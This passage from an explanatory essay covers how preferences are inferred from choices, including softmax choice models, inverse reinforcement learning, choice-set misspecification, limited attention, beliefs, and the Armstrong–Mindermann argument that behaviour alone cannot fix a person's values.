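An observer can also use the rule to infer values from choices. The natural logarithm of the probability of tea divided by the probability of coffee equals d/s, the difference in value measured in units of the noise, s. If she orders tea 80 per cent of the time and coffee 20 per cent, tea is worth ln 4, or 1.39, noise units more to her than coffee. With 99 per cent tea, the difference would be 4.6 units. With 100 per cent tea, the formula gives no finite answer, and the observer knows only that the difference is large. The observer can therefore measure the strength of her preference only if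 she sometimes orders coffee. A precise estimate also requires plenty of data, since 80 teas in 100 orders are compatible with any difference from about 0.9 to 1.9 units.

Economists use the Gumbel distribution partly for convenience. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive and explain that it gives a simple formula, whereas the normal distribution requires heavy computation. Assuming that the shocks are independent can also lead to odd predictions. Suppose the café starts listing the same tea twice, under two brand names. The softmax rule gives each listing four times the weight of coffee, so coffee's predicted share drops from one order in five to one in nine. But a woman who wants coffee one morning in five will presumably keep ordering it that often. The rule treats the shocks to the two listings as unrelated, although a mood that favours one also favours the other. The estimate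 therefore depends on how the observer divides the menu into alternatives.

### Hidden reasons or mistakes

The same percentages could also arise if tea is always better for the woman and she chooses wrongly one morning in five, because she is half asleep or misjudges what she will enjoy. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir used the softmax rule this way in 2007, in a method called Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. They treat s as a measure of how error-prone she is, while McFadden treats it as a measure of how much the observer doesn't know about what affects her choice.

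Her orders alone don't show whether coffee is the better drink for her on the mornings she picks it or a mistake, but a café owner thinking of dropping coffee would want to know. In this example, coffee has a usual value of 0 and tea 1.39, in noise units. If she always picks the drink that is best for her that morning, the average value of her choice under the softmax model is the natural logarithm of (4 + 1), or 1.61. With tea alone she would get 1.39, so dropping coffee would lower her average by 0.22. If her coffees are mistakes, she currently gets 1.39 on four mornings out of five and 0 on the fifth, an average of 1.11, so dropping coffee would raise her average by 0.28.

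The readings can also make different predictions when one choice leads to another. Suppose she is deciding between two equally distant cafés, one selling both drinks and one selling only tea. If she expects to know what she wants when she gets there, the café with both is worth 0.22 more to her, and she should choose it about 56 per cent of the time. Ramachandran and Amir's method values each café as if she would always take the better drink once inside, so both are worth 1.39 and she should choose each half the time. In principle, an observer could tell the two models apart by watching which café she walks to, though it would take hundreds of mornings.

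Some machine-learning researchers get the same softmax rule by adding a bonus for unpredictability to the reward. The bonus is useful for training a machine, which has to keep trying different acts to learn. Rawat and Rust find it puzzling as an account of people, because it isn't clear why anyone should care how random their own behaviour is. They prefer a result that Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay published in 2015. If finding out about the options takes effort and a person decides sensibly how much effort to make, their choices also follow a softmax rule. Such a person makes mistakes, but only those that weren't worth the effort of avoiding.

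### From single choices to sequences

Most of what people do consists of many small acts whose rewards come later. A driver turns left at a junction, for example, because of where the road leads. Inverse reinforcement learning applies the reasoning above to such sequences. The softmax rule now uses an act's expected total reward, with future rewards discounted, instead of the value of a drink. Economists began developing nearly the same method, called dynamic discrete choice, more than a decade earlier.

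To find the reward function, a programmer usually lists features of each action, such as minutes spent, metres climbed and turns across traffic, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The programmer guesses the weights, and a computer uses them to work backwards from the destination to find the value of being at each junction, and forwards from the start to find which routes a softmax driver would take. If real drivers climb less than the simulated ones, the programmer makes the weight on climbing more negative. The process stops when the simulated and real drivers have the same average for every feature.

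The earliest methods made less allowance for mistakes. Ng and Russell originally proposed looking for a reward function that scored the observed behaviour above every alternative by a clear margin. Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2010 that real behaviour is noisy and sometimes poor, and that no list of features includes everything a person cared about. They suggested choosing the most random policy that still matches people's averages on the listed features, to assume as little as possible beyond the data. This policy is again the softmax rule. An early version of this approach correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the Pittsburgh taxi drivers' routes that the researchers had held back for testing.

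The Google Maps study mentioned earlier, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), used the same approach on a road network with some 200 million situations. The researchers collected two weeks of trips by people using the app's navigation. They compared routes from the learned reward function with those from a simpler system, which picks the fastest route after adding hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, the simpler system exactly matched the route that drivers took 43 per cent of the time, and the learned reward function 50 per cent, a relative improvement of 16 per cent. For mopeds and other two-wheelers in the test cities, the share rose from 45 to 56 per cent, a relative improvement of 24 per cent.

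These are substantial gains for a product that so many people use, but it is less clear how far the learned numbers measure what drivers value. In nine test cities, learning weights for general features of roads raised the match from 42.7 to 45.5 per cent. Giving every stretch of road its own adjustable reward, about 360 million numbers, raised it to 49.3 per cent. Some of those numbers correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and so gave it a large penalty. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large positive reward for the stretch with the gate, even though drivers do not value the gate itself. The researchers acknowledge that some learned rewards will not reflect travellers' true preferences. The trips also came from people who were using the app for directions, so presumably some of them took a route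 because the app had suggested it.

Even where the weights are meaningful, they seldom correspond to anything a person would call a value. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) start instead from a list of named values. Their method learns how well each act serves each value and how much weight an agent gives each value. They tested it on simulated firefighters and on simulated travellers in a road network modelled on Shanghai's. The travellers' weights were hard to learn because the values were correlated. If the quickest road is usually also the safest, taking it doesn't show whether the traveller cared about speed or safety.

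### Treating other behaviour as choice

People also reveal what they want by grabbing a robot's arm, shouting at it or switching it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a single way to interpret all of these. The programmer specifies the person's choice set and then works out which robot behaviour each option stands for. The second step is necessary because the reward function scores only the robot's behaviour, not the person's shove or sentence. The softmax rule then applies as before, so the person is more likely to choose an option if it stands for robot behaviour with a higher reward.

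| What the person does | What they could have done | Robot behaviour that the act stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two paths shown | Picked the other | The path picked |
| Demonstrates a path | Demonstrated any other path | The path demonstrated |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Pushed it differently | The planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Switches the robot off | Left it running | Staying where it is from then on |
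| Gives an instruction | Given a different one | Any path that fits the words |
| Scolds the robot | Praised it | What the person had expected it to do |
| Leaves a room in a certain state | Left it in another | The human behaviour that could have led to that state |

When a person switches a robot off, comparing that choice with leaving it running gives evidence that whatever the robot was about to do was worse than doing nothing. Without the comparison, the act is only a signal to stop. Suppose the programmer thinks the robot's plan is equally likely to have been worth 2 noise units or −2, with stopping worth 0. Under the softmax rule, a person has about a 12 per cent chance of switching off a robot with the good plan and an 88 per cent chance of switching off one with the bad plan. Once the person presses the switch, the probability that the plan was bad rises from 50 to 88 per cent, and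 the robot can avoid similar plans in future.

The same reasoning helps a robot interpret language. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by standing still for ever. But the speaker could have said "Stand still" and didn't, which suggests that they don't want it to stand still.

The state of a room is the least obvious case, and Jeon and colleagues adapt it from earlier work by Rohin Shah and others. A robot enters a room where it can reach its goal by a paved path or across a spotless carpet. If people have been crossing the room for weeks, they could have worn a track in the carpet and evidently took care not to, so the robot can infer that it should keep off the carpet too, without having seen anyone walk through the room. This inference depends on an assumption about the past, because a spotless carpet laid this morning is no evidence of where people like to walk.

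A demonstration usually reveals more than a single comparison, because the person chooses it over more alternatives. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot must cross a small grid with a rug in it. A comparison between two paths that both reach the goal can show that the person wants the robot to stay off the rug, but not that the person cares about reaching the goal. A demonstration shows both, since the person could have demonstrated a path that didn't reach the goal. In their experiments, demonstrations were the most informative kind of feedback at the start, when the robot had little information, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning.

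This approach can treat almost anything a person does as a choice from a set of options, but that breadth calls for caution because the programmer has to supply the set. The options are visible when a person chooses between two paths on a screen, but nobody observes all the paths a person might have demonstrated or all the sentences they might have said. Jeon and colleagues warn that getting such a set wrong can worsen the estimate of the reward.

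### What perfect rationality leaves open

A quantity is *identified* if the data and the stated assumptions together fix it uniquely. The woman's reward function is not identified even if none of these difficulties arises, that is, even if she is perfectly rational and the observer knows her choice set, how her shocks are distributed and how much she discounts the future, and has watched her long enough to be sure of her policy.

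The softmax rule recovers only differences in value. Values of 1.39 for tea and 0 for coffee predict the same choices as 101.39 and 100, or −98.61 and −100. An observer therefore can't tell whether a woman who orders tea four times in five loves both drinks or can hardly stand either. Nor can the observer compare the strength of her preference with someone else's. If a man also orders tea four times in five, his difference equals hers in noise units, but his noise unit may be ten times the size of hers.

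Sequences of acts leave more room for error. Suppose there are ten situations with three possible acts in each. Her policy gives the observer two independent numbers per situation, because the three probabilities must add up to 1. That makes 20 numbers from which to recover 30 rewards, which is one too few for every situation. The gap has a precise form, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999 as *potential-based reward shaping*. Take any reward function r and attach an arbitrary number h to each situation. Then define a new reward function:

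new reward = r + (discount × expected h of the next situation) − h of the present situation.

Rawat and Rust report that a person with the new reward function behaves exactly like a person with the old one, whatever numbers the observer picks for h. Each step along a path adds the h of the situation it leads to, and the next step subtracts it. Only the h of the starting point remains, and it is the same for every act available there.

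The woman from the first section, who avoided coffee because of her sleep, is an example. With the lost sleep discounted at 0.9, her coffee was worth 3 − (0.9 × 4) = −0.6 points and her tea 2, a difference of 2.6. If h is −4 for a sleepless night and 0 everywhere else, the new reward for coffee at the counter is 3 + 0.9 × (−4) − 0 = −0.6, the new reward for the sleepless night is −4 − (−4) = 0, and tea stays at 2. Under the new function, she dislikes the taste of coffee and doesn't mind lying awake. Tea is still worth 2.6 points more than coffee, so with a noise unit of 1 point both functions predict that she orders tea 93 per cent of the time.

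Then the café switches to a decaffeinated coffee that tastes the same, so coffee no longer leads to a sleepless night. Under the original reward function, coffee is now worth 3 against tea's 2, and she should order it 73 per cent of the time. Under the reshaped one, coffee is still worth −0.6, and she should order it 7 per cent of the time. An observer who inferred the reshaped function could fit her past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what she orders after the switch.

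The same failure has occurred in simulated robots. In a 2018 study by Justin Fu and colleagues, a four-legged "ant" learned to walk using a method that mixes up what is rewarding with how the ant's body works. When the researchers disabled two of its legs, it failed completely. An ant trained with a method that tries to separate the reward from the workings of the body learned a new way to crawl. This separation is guaranteed to work only if the outcome of every act is certain and the reward depends only on the situation, which is rarely true of people.

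Some predictions are reliable even though the reward function is not identified. If a new tax makes tea worth 1 point less to the woman, both of her reward functions predict that tea's lead over coffee falls from 2.6 to 1.6, because the tax changes a reward by a known amount without changing the consequences of either drink. Decaf does change the consequences, so the two functions give different predictions about it.

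Choices alone don't determine rewards, so economists often assume that they know the reward for one act in every situation and calculate the rest from people's choices. A recent study of people who read serial fiction online, for example, set the reward for giving up on a story at zero. But researchers choose this number themselves. If giving up is really a relief in some situations and a disappointment in others, the model will fit past behaviour just as well but may make wrong predictions when something changes.

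Where possible, a better remedy is to watch the same person in more than one environment. Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments are enough to identify rewards up to a constant, provided that acts have sufficiently different consequences in each. The two versions of the café meet that condition. The observer learns from the decaf version that the taste of coffee is worth 1 point more to the woman than the taste of tea, and knows from the original version that ordinary coffee is worth 2.6 points less than tea overall. The sleepless night must account for the difference of 3.6 points, which is a loss of 4 points that night multiplied by the discount factor of 0.9. Moving the café's counter to the other side of the room would not have helped the observer, because each drink would still have had the same consequences.

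## Which alternatives count

The methods described so far all start from a choice set whose contents the observer usually knows. In practice, the observer often has to guess them. "What she could have ordered" can mean at least four things, and each supports a different conclusion about her values.

Suppose the café can serve tea, coffee, decaf and hot chocolate. The staff would make hot chocolate for anyone who asked, but it isn't on the menu and the woman doesn't know about it. She saw a poster for the decaf last week but doesn't think of it this morning. She weighs tea against coffee and orders tea. The observer at the next table wrongly believes that the coffee machine is broken and that tea was her only option.

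| Choice set | Drinks in it | What her order seems to show |
|---|---|---|
| What was physically possible | Tea, coffee, decaf, hot chocolate | She likes tea best of the four |
| What she knew of | Tea, coffee, decaf | She prefers tea even to decaf, so she isn't just avoiding caffeine |
| What she considered | Tea, coffee | She prefers tea to coffee, for its taste or its lower caffeine |
| What the observer assumes | Tea | Nothing about which drink she prefers |

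A person can turn down a drink because of her values only if she thought of it. The *considered set*, the part of the choice set that she noticed and weighed, is therefore the best basis for inferring her values. Options she didn't think of provide weaker evidence. If she loved hot chocolate, she might have asked for it, so not asking is some evidence about her tastes, but much weaker evidence than turning it down would have been.

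### When a robot assumes the wrong set

The observer sees the order but has to guess which options the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot guesses wrong. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging, and the other is cheap and dull-looking but contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes he compared the two will infer that he likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

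Freedman and colleagues left out cases in which a person does something outside the set of options the robot assumes they have. In those cases, the robot can detect that its assumptions are wrong and switch to a safe behaviour. Errors are more dangerous when the person's act is in the assumed set and the robot has no sign of a mistake. The researchers sorted these errors by how the assumed set differs from the person's real one, and by whether the person could really have taken the best option in either set. The last column of the table gives the average harm in their simulations.

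| Class | The robot's assumed set | Could the person take the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out some real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Has all the real options and some false ones | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Leaves out some real options and adds false ones | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Has all the real options and some false ones | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Leaves out some real options and adds false ones | No | 2.059 |

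Class B1 does not exist, because if the robot's list includes only options the person really had, none of them can be better than the person's best option.

The simulations used four grids of 20 by 20 squares, some of which contained lava. A robot started in the top left corner and had 35 steps to reach a goal in the bottom right. The robot knew that reaching the goal was worth 2 points, but it had to learn how much the person minded lava and delay. For each class of error, the researchers drew six random pairs of sets on each grid, or 24 pairs per class. A simulated person then demonstrated the best path in the real set. The robot interpreted this demonstration once using the real set and once using the wrong one, and planned a route from each interpretation. Regret is the number of points the robot lost by relying on the wrong set, measured by the person's true reward function. It can be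 negative, because a wrong assumption sometimes brings the robot closer to the truth by chance.

The median regret was zero in every class, so a typical error didn't make the robot's route any worse. The average in class B3 was 2.06 points, about as bad as never reaching the goal, but this figure is rough because it depended heavily on a few very large regrets. The worst pair had a regret of 24.7 points, half the total for all 24 pairs. No pair in A3 or B2 had a regret above 1.64 points, so the very large regrets do seem to be particular to B3.

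Classes A1 and A2 cancel out exactly because swapping the person's actual set with the set the robot assumed turns any A1 error into an A2 error. The best option is in both sets, so the person demonstrates the same path in both cases, and the robot's loss in one equals its gain in the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero whenever the person would pick the same option from either set and each mix-up is as likely as its reverse. Real mix-ups need not be balanced in this way.

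The researchers also tested an error that people might plausibly cause. On a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, since "goal" in ordinary speech often means the end. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, so it also considered a lava-free path that ended elsewhere. The person demonstrated a long path that went through lava. The robot inferred that the person had rejected the lava-free path, which the person had never considered. This mistake led to a loss of 0.67 points, a third of the value of reaching the goal.

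### How the inference ends up backwards

In the worst cases, the robot learns the opposite of the truth. In an invented example, a person who hates lava can demonstrate only two paths, one that crosses five squares of lava and one that crosses nine. They demonstrate the path with five. The robot uses the softmax rule and starts with three equally likely hypotheses: each square of lava is worth −1, 0 or +1 noise units to the person.

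If the robot knows the real set of alternatives, it expects someone who hates lava to choose five squares of lava over nine in 98 per cent of cases, someone indifferent to do so in half, and someone who loves lava in 2 per cent. When the person chooses five, the robot raises its probability that they hate lava from 33 to 65 per cent.

Now suppose the robot wrongly believes that the person chose between a path crossing one square of lava and a path crossing five. The person took the five-square path. Given those options, someone who hates lava would do this only 2 per cent of the time, and someone who loves it 98 per cent of the time. The robot ends up 65 per cent sure that the person loves lava and only about 1 per cent sure that they hate it. Its arithmetic is correct, but it compared the person's choice with a path with less lava that didn't exist, because it didn't know about the path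 with more lava that the person avoided.

If the robot instead assumes that all three paths were available, it infers from the choice of five squares that the person probably neither hates lava nor loves it, since someone who hated it would have taken the path with one square and someone who loved it the path with nine. The robot becomes 90 per cent sure that the person doesn't care about lava, with 5 per cent on each of the other hypotheses. This is still wrong, but a robot that thinks lava doesn't matter is less dangerous than one that seeks it out.

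Freedman and colleagues conclude that programmers should err on the side of assuming a large set of options. A set that includes everything the person could really have done also includes the options they rejected as worse, and those prevent a complete reversal of the inferred preferences. In the simulations, robots that assumed too many options tended to be underconfident, while robots that only left some out tended to be overconfident.

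The advice to assume a large set fails for the peanut shopper. He considered only one pack, so there is no rejected option for a larger set to include. The robot goes wrong because it assumes he considered more options than he did. The lava-free path caused the same problem. Assuming a large set helps most when the robot might otherwise miss an option the person considered and rejected. It helps less when the person overlooked a good option, which probably happens often in shops. Freedman and colleagues mostly drew their sets at random, which they say is unrealistic, so their averages don't show how common either kind of error is. They also suggest that a robot could check with the person when a choice looks odd, which would take one question in the shop.

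### Finding out what a person noticed

When an observer can't ask a person which options she noticed, he can sometimes infer this from her choices, but only with some assumption about attention. Without one, her choices would fit any preferences, because she might have overlooked everything except what she chose.

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, propose a weak assumption: if someone hasn't noticed an option, taking it away doesn't change what she considers. Let S be everything on offer and C(S) the part she considers. Then for any option x that isn't in C(S),

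C(S without x) = C(S).

Someone who looks only at the first page of search results examines the same options after a result on page two is deleted, since page one hasn't changed. The same is true of someone who decides sensibly which options are worth examining. If an option she left out as not worth examining disappears, she has no reason to examine another.

This is enough for an observer to infer preferences from certain changes in choice. Suppose two bicycle shops each stock ten models. A cyclist always goes to the shop with the larger range, or the nearer one if they tie, and buys the bicycle she likes best there. She buys a green one from the nearer shop. Then that shop stops selling a red model, and she buys a blue one from the other shop instead. Her choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, because the green and blue bicycles were both on sale each time. But removing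 the red bicycle changed her choice, so it must have changed which bicycles she considered, which means she must have noticed the red one. Since she bought the green one anyway, she prefers green to red. The observer can't tell whether she prefers green to blue, because she never saw the two together.

Oddly, perfectly consistent people therefore reveal the least about their preferences. If removing an unchosen option never changes what a person chooses, an observer can't rule out that the person saw only the chosen option each time. The usual inference from consistent choices to a ranking therefore depends on assuming that the person saw every option.

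The assumption about attention can also fail. Masatlioglu and colleagues mention a rival model in which shoppers notice a product more easily when there are fewer others on the shelf. Removing an unnoticed pack of peanuts could then make the shopper notice the cheap one. His choice would change, and the observer would wrongly conclude that he had seen and rejected the removed pack.

### Drug plans that nobody compares

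Companies and governments seldom remove options as an experiment, but prices change all the time. *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) uses these price changes to infer how much people consider the alternatives. Suppose a woman has an insurance plan and could switch to a rival. If she compares all the plans every year, a $100 rise in the price of her own plan should make her as likely to switch as a $100 cut in the price of every other plan, because both change the price difference by $100. If she looks at other plans only when she is unhappy with her own bill, she may switch after the rise but not notice the cuts. The more the two responses differ, the less attention people give to other plans.

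To check the method, the researchers ran a laboratory experiment in which participants chose repeatedly from varying subsets of ten goods. They withheld the record of which goods were available each time from the statistical model. Using the choices alone, the model accurately estimated how often each good had been available and what the participants preferred. A standard model, based on the assumption that everyone could choose from all ten goods, gave wrong estimates of how demand responded to prices.

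They then studied Medicare Part D, the American public programme that covers prescription drugs, mostly for older people. More than 90 per cent of its members stick with their existing plan. They might like it, or find it hard to get used to another, or they might never look at the alternatives. The difference matters for a proposal to move people automatically to cheaper plans and let them opt out. If people compare all the plans and stay because switching is hard for them, they will opt straight back, and the policy will achieve nothing. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl estimated that inattention was common. In their model, moving everyone to a cheaper plan brings negligible benefits on average, because people have some difficulty getting used to a new plan, but moving only those who would save at least $300 brings large benefits.

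Other evidence from the programme supports this. *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* examines cases where low-income members' default plan changed for reasons outside their control, and estimates that 96 per cent of them followed the new default. If they had stayed in the old plan because they valued it, many should have switched back.

The price method needs a model of how attention works. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, for example, assume that people either keep their default without looking at the alternatives or choose actively. But someone who compares every plan would also respond unequally if she resents a price rise more than she welcomes an equal discount, and an observer could mistake her resentment for inattention.

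### Constraints that look like preferences

A person's choice set excludes options she can't take as well as those she hasn't noticed. If an observer doesn't know that she can't take an option, she will seem to dislike it. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of methods for modelling how people travel, warn that a flexible reward function can absorb the effect of unavailable alternatives. The function then fits past journeys well but poorly predicts the effects of a new road or toll.

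A woman spends 45 Saturdays out of 50 at home and the other five at the park. An observer who assumes that she could have gone to the park every week will infer from the softmax rule that she values home ln 9, or 2.2, noise units more than the park. But she has no car and could get a lift on only ten of those Saturdays. She went to the park on five of the ten, which suggests that she likes the park and home equally. If the council ran a bus to the park, the first estimate predicts that she would go one Saturday in ten, while the correct one predicts one in two. A council using the first estimate might decide against the bus because people like her don't seem to want it.

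Some obstacles are harder to classify. Suppose she stays at home because she has a small child and nobody to look after him. She could physically leave him alone and go out, so whether she had a choice depends on which value the observer is asking about, as with the student told to defend Castro. Her staying at home shows that she cares about her child's safety, but it is almost no evidence of whether she likes the park. To learn that, the observer has to look at Saturdays when she has a babysitter.

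People who don't know about an option and people who can't use it can leave identical records of behaviour, but they need different help. A leaflet about a bus service would help someone who doesn't know it exists, but not someone who lives where no bus runs. Travel data rarely show which is the case. Tran and colleagues point out that a road network contains an enormous number of possible routes, and the analyst doesn't observe which ones a traveller considered.

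### Eating wasabi by mistake

So far, the person has known what the options she noticed were like. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) discusses what happens when this isn't so. Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste, believing it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes spoonfuls of wasabi will make poor predictions about what he will choose to eat.

Philosophers use cases like this against the view that a preference is nothing more than a pattern in what somebody chooses. If it were, the observer would need only Sam's choices to know his preferences. But the same choice reveals a liking for wasabi if he knew what was on the spoon, and a liking for avocado if he didn't. So the observer also needs to know what Sam believed. This is called the argument from belief. (A separate argument concerns whether preferences cause choices.)

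*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts that beliefs matter but denies that this refutes the theory. Thoma proposes including the person's beliefs in the description of the options. Sam chose what he took to be avocado cream over eating nothing, and his preference can still be just the pattern in his choices when observers describe them this way. According to Beck, Thoma requires the description to fit what the person believes about the options and their consequences, and to include any feature if believing it is there would change what the person chooses in some situation.

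Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, gives an example of why features matter. She drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, although both are in the house on both days, because on the second day she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Her choices appear inconsistent if her flatmate describes the options only as "coffee" and "tea", but they are consistent once he includes whether she has a meeting that day.

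Beck objects that this implicitly relies on preferences. Believing that there is a meeting changes her choice because she cares about keeping calm. So to decide which features belong in the description, the flatmate has to find out what she cares about, even if he calls it something else.

This objection seems only partly right. The flatmate could notice that she switches to tea on meeting days without knowing why, and so add meetings to his descriptions. But he does have to know what she believes, since a meeting she has forgotten won't change what she drinks. Beliefs are hard to find out without making assumptions about desires. If Sam spreads the green paste thickly on toast, this suggests he thinks it is avocado, but only to someone who assumes he wouldn't want that much wasabi.

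In *Objects of revealed preference*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that inferring preferences from choices requires more detail about the chooser's beliefs than Thoma's proposal allows for. Suppose someone knows that one cup contains water and another petrol, but mistakes one for the other and takes the petrol. Describing her options as "taking water" and "taking petrol" seems to fit her beliefs about what is on offer, but under that description her choice shows a preference for petrol. People can also be unsure what an option is. Suppose an apple is worth 5 to someone, a banana 3 and a wax apple −2. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the apple is wax, taking it is worth (0.9 × 5) − (0.1 × 2) = 4.3, so she takes it. If she thinks the chance is 50 per cent, taking it is worth only 1.5, so she takes the banana. To infer her tastes from her choice, the observer needs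 to know how likely she thought it was that the apple was wax. Schwarz suggests describing her act as taking the thing that looks like an apple, which leaves open whether it is wax.

Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when a person compares clips of a robot's behaviour. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly and prefers a clip in which it moves to the left edge of a grid. The person believes the robot will then reappear on the right, near the treasure, but the left edge is a dead end. If the observing system has an accurate model of the grid and assumes that the person does too, it infers that there is something valuable at the left edge.

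Marklund and Van Roy instead score each clip by the reward collected in it plus the person's own estimate of the reward that will follow. The mistaken belief then affects that estimate without distorting the reward. They prove that this recovers the person's goals even if the beliefs are wrong, as long as a reward function can express those goals and the person judges each clip by how they imagine it continuing. The result is encouraging, but the method works by estimating beliefs alongside values.

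An observer therefore needs to know what a person noticed, what she took it to be and how sure she was before drawing any conclusion about her values. Thoma calls her concession, which includes beliefs but leaves out desires, a limited mentalism. In practice, it still rules out inferring preferences from behaviour alone.

### When the menu changes the option

Even complete knowledge of what a person noticed and believed may not be enough to infer their values if what an option means depends on what else is available. Amartya Sen gave the example of a dinner guest who would like the last apple in a basket but politely takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. Adding a second apple that she doesn't take reverses her choice between the first apple and nothing, which the weak axiom forbids.

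A person who takes an apple when there are two but declines the last one is behaving sensibly, because only taking the last apple deprives somebody else of one. Her choices are consistent if the observer describes taking the last apple and taking one of two as different acts.

The method for detecting attention correctly implies that she noticed the second apple, because removing it changes her choice. But if her ranking of the first apple and nothing is fixed, the method also implies that she overlooked either the apple when it was the only one in the basket or the option of taking nothing when there were two, and she overlooked neither. An observer could explain this kind of reversal by inattention or by manners, and these two choices alone don't show which explanation is right.

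Describing acts more finely also creates a problem. Schwarz imagines someone who picks an apple over a banana. Perhaps she wanted to leave the banana for him, or preferred whatever was on the left, or preferred taking an apple on a Monday afternoon in Paris. An observer who allows for everything she might care about has to include all these details in the description. No option then ever appears twice, so her choices can't be inconsistent, and her past choices don't help predict her next one.

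Economists usually avoid this by assuming that people care only about the goods they end up with. The guest's politeness then looks like a dislike of apples. Schwarz rejects this solution for anyone who wants to know what people really value, and says he knows of no good one. Thoma's rule about features is at least a practical start. An observer can offer the guest baskets with one apple and with two, on Mondays and on Tuesdays. If her choice changes with the number of apples but not with the day, the observer includes only the number in the description. This requires watching her at many dinners and assuming that her tastes don't change between them. It also works only for features that the observer thinks of testing.

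### Options that are nearly the same

The opposite problem arises when an observer treats two options as different but the person regards them as the same. This distorts inferences about values as well as predictions made with the softmax rule, which the earlier example of one tea listed under two brand names showed. In the standard illustration, a commuter travels by car half the time and by bus half the time, so the two are worth the same to her. Then the bus company paints half of its red buses blue. She doesn't care about the colour, and now goes by car 50 per cent of the time, by red bus 25 per cent and by blue bus 25 per cent. An observer who treats these as three separate options infers that the car is worth ln 2, or 0.69, noise units more to her than either bus, even though her preferences haven't changed.

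The mistake can be much larger when a robot learns from demonstrations, because almost every path has countless near-copies. Suppose a person can move a cup round the left or the right of a vase and doesn't mind which. If the robot's list contains 99 slightly different paths on the left and one on the right, the softmax rule predicts that the person will go right only one time in a hundred. When the person goes right, the robot takes it as strong evidence that they prefer that side.

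Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed a fix in 2020. Their model gives a path less weight the more it resembles other available paths. In the simplest case, it divides an option's weight by the number of copies. If car and bus have equal value, the car keeps a weight of 1 and each bus gets a half. The model then predicts the commuter's real choices, and an observer who uses it to infer her preferences correctly concludes that she likes both equally. Bobu and colleagues found that the model explained people's behaviour better than the ordinary softmax rule and made a robot's inferences more accurate. Transport researchers make similar corrections for routes that share stretches of road, as Tran and colleagues describe.

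The repair depends on a measure of similarity, which the programmer has to choose. Two paths might count as similar if they are close together in space, or if they pass equally near the vase. For the buses, the programmer has to decide whether colour matters. Most commuters would treat red and blue buses as the same, but someone who knows that the blue ones have wheelchair ramps would not.

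## Separating what people value from how they decide

Suppose an observer knows which drinks the woman in the café considers, what she believes about them, and what she would order in every situation she could face. Watching her any longer would teach him nothing. If she always picked the best drink for her, he could work out her rewards, apart from the shaping terms described earlier. But people put things off, give in to temptation and misjudge what they will enjoy, so he has to use the same record to work out both what she values and how she gets from her values to her orders.

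Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the record can't settle both. They treat a policy as the output of a *planner*, which is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all biases and mistakes:

planner(reward function) = policy.

The observer knows only the person's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits every policy if the planner is free to vary. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces her actual policy whatever reward function it receives. So even a complete record of her behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function, even one on which she hates every drink she has ordered.

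### Readings that fit everything she does

Say the woman comes in twice a day and can order tea or coffee. She orders tea in the morning and coffee in the evening. A friend explains that tea would be better for her both times, because coffee makes her jittery in the morning and keeps her awake at night. The friend says she orders coffee in the evening because she is tired by then and gives in to the smell. The table compares this explanation with three that fit her behaviour trivially, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate.

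| Reading | Morning reward (tea, coffee) | Evening reward (tea, coffee) | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her friend's | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Takes the higher reward in the morning, and coffee in the evening |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Takes tea in the morning and coffee in the evening, whatever the rewards |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Takes the higher reward |
| Reversed | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Takes the lower reward |

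All four readings predict the same orders. On the indifferent reading, she cares about nothing and follows a fixed routine. On the greedy reading, the only thing she values is doing what she does. On the reversed reading, she dislikes everything she orders and reliably picks the worse drink. She makes one mistake a day according to her friend, none on the indifferent and greedy readings, and two on the reversed reading.

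These differences matter when someone acts on her behalf. Suppose a machine brings her whichever drink has the higher reward. It would bring tea both times under her friend's reading, what she already orders under the greedy reading, and coffee in the morning and tea in the evening under the reversed reading.

A cautious machine can't avoid the problem. Suppose one drink is worth 1 to her and the other −1, and the machine doesn't know which is which. If it always brings tea, it may lose 2 points every time. The best it can do is toss a coin, which loses 1 point on average. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever a machine does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

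Watching her in a second café doesn't help either, because the observer already knows what she would do there, and each degenerate reading can reproduce that behaviour. Watching a rational person in a second setting, by contrast, can identify their rewards.

### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't settle it

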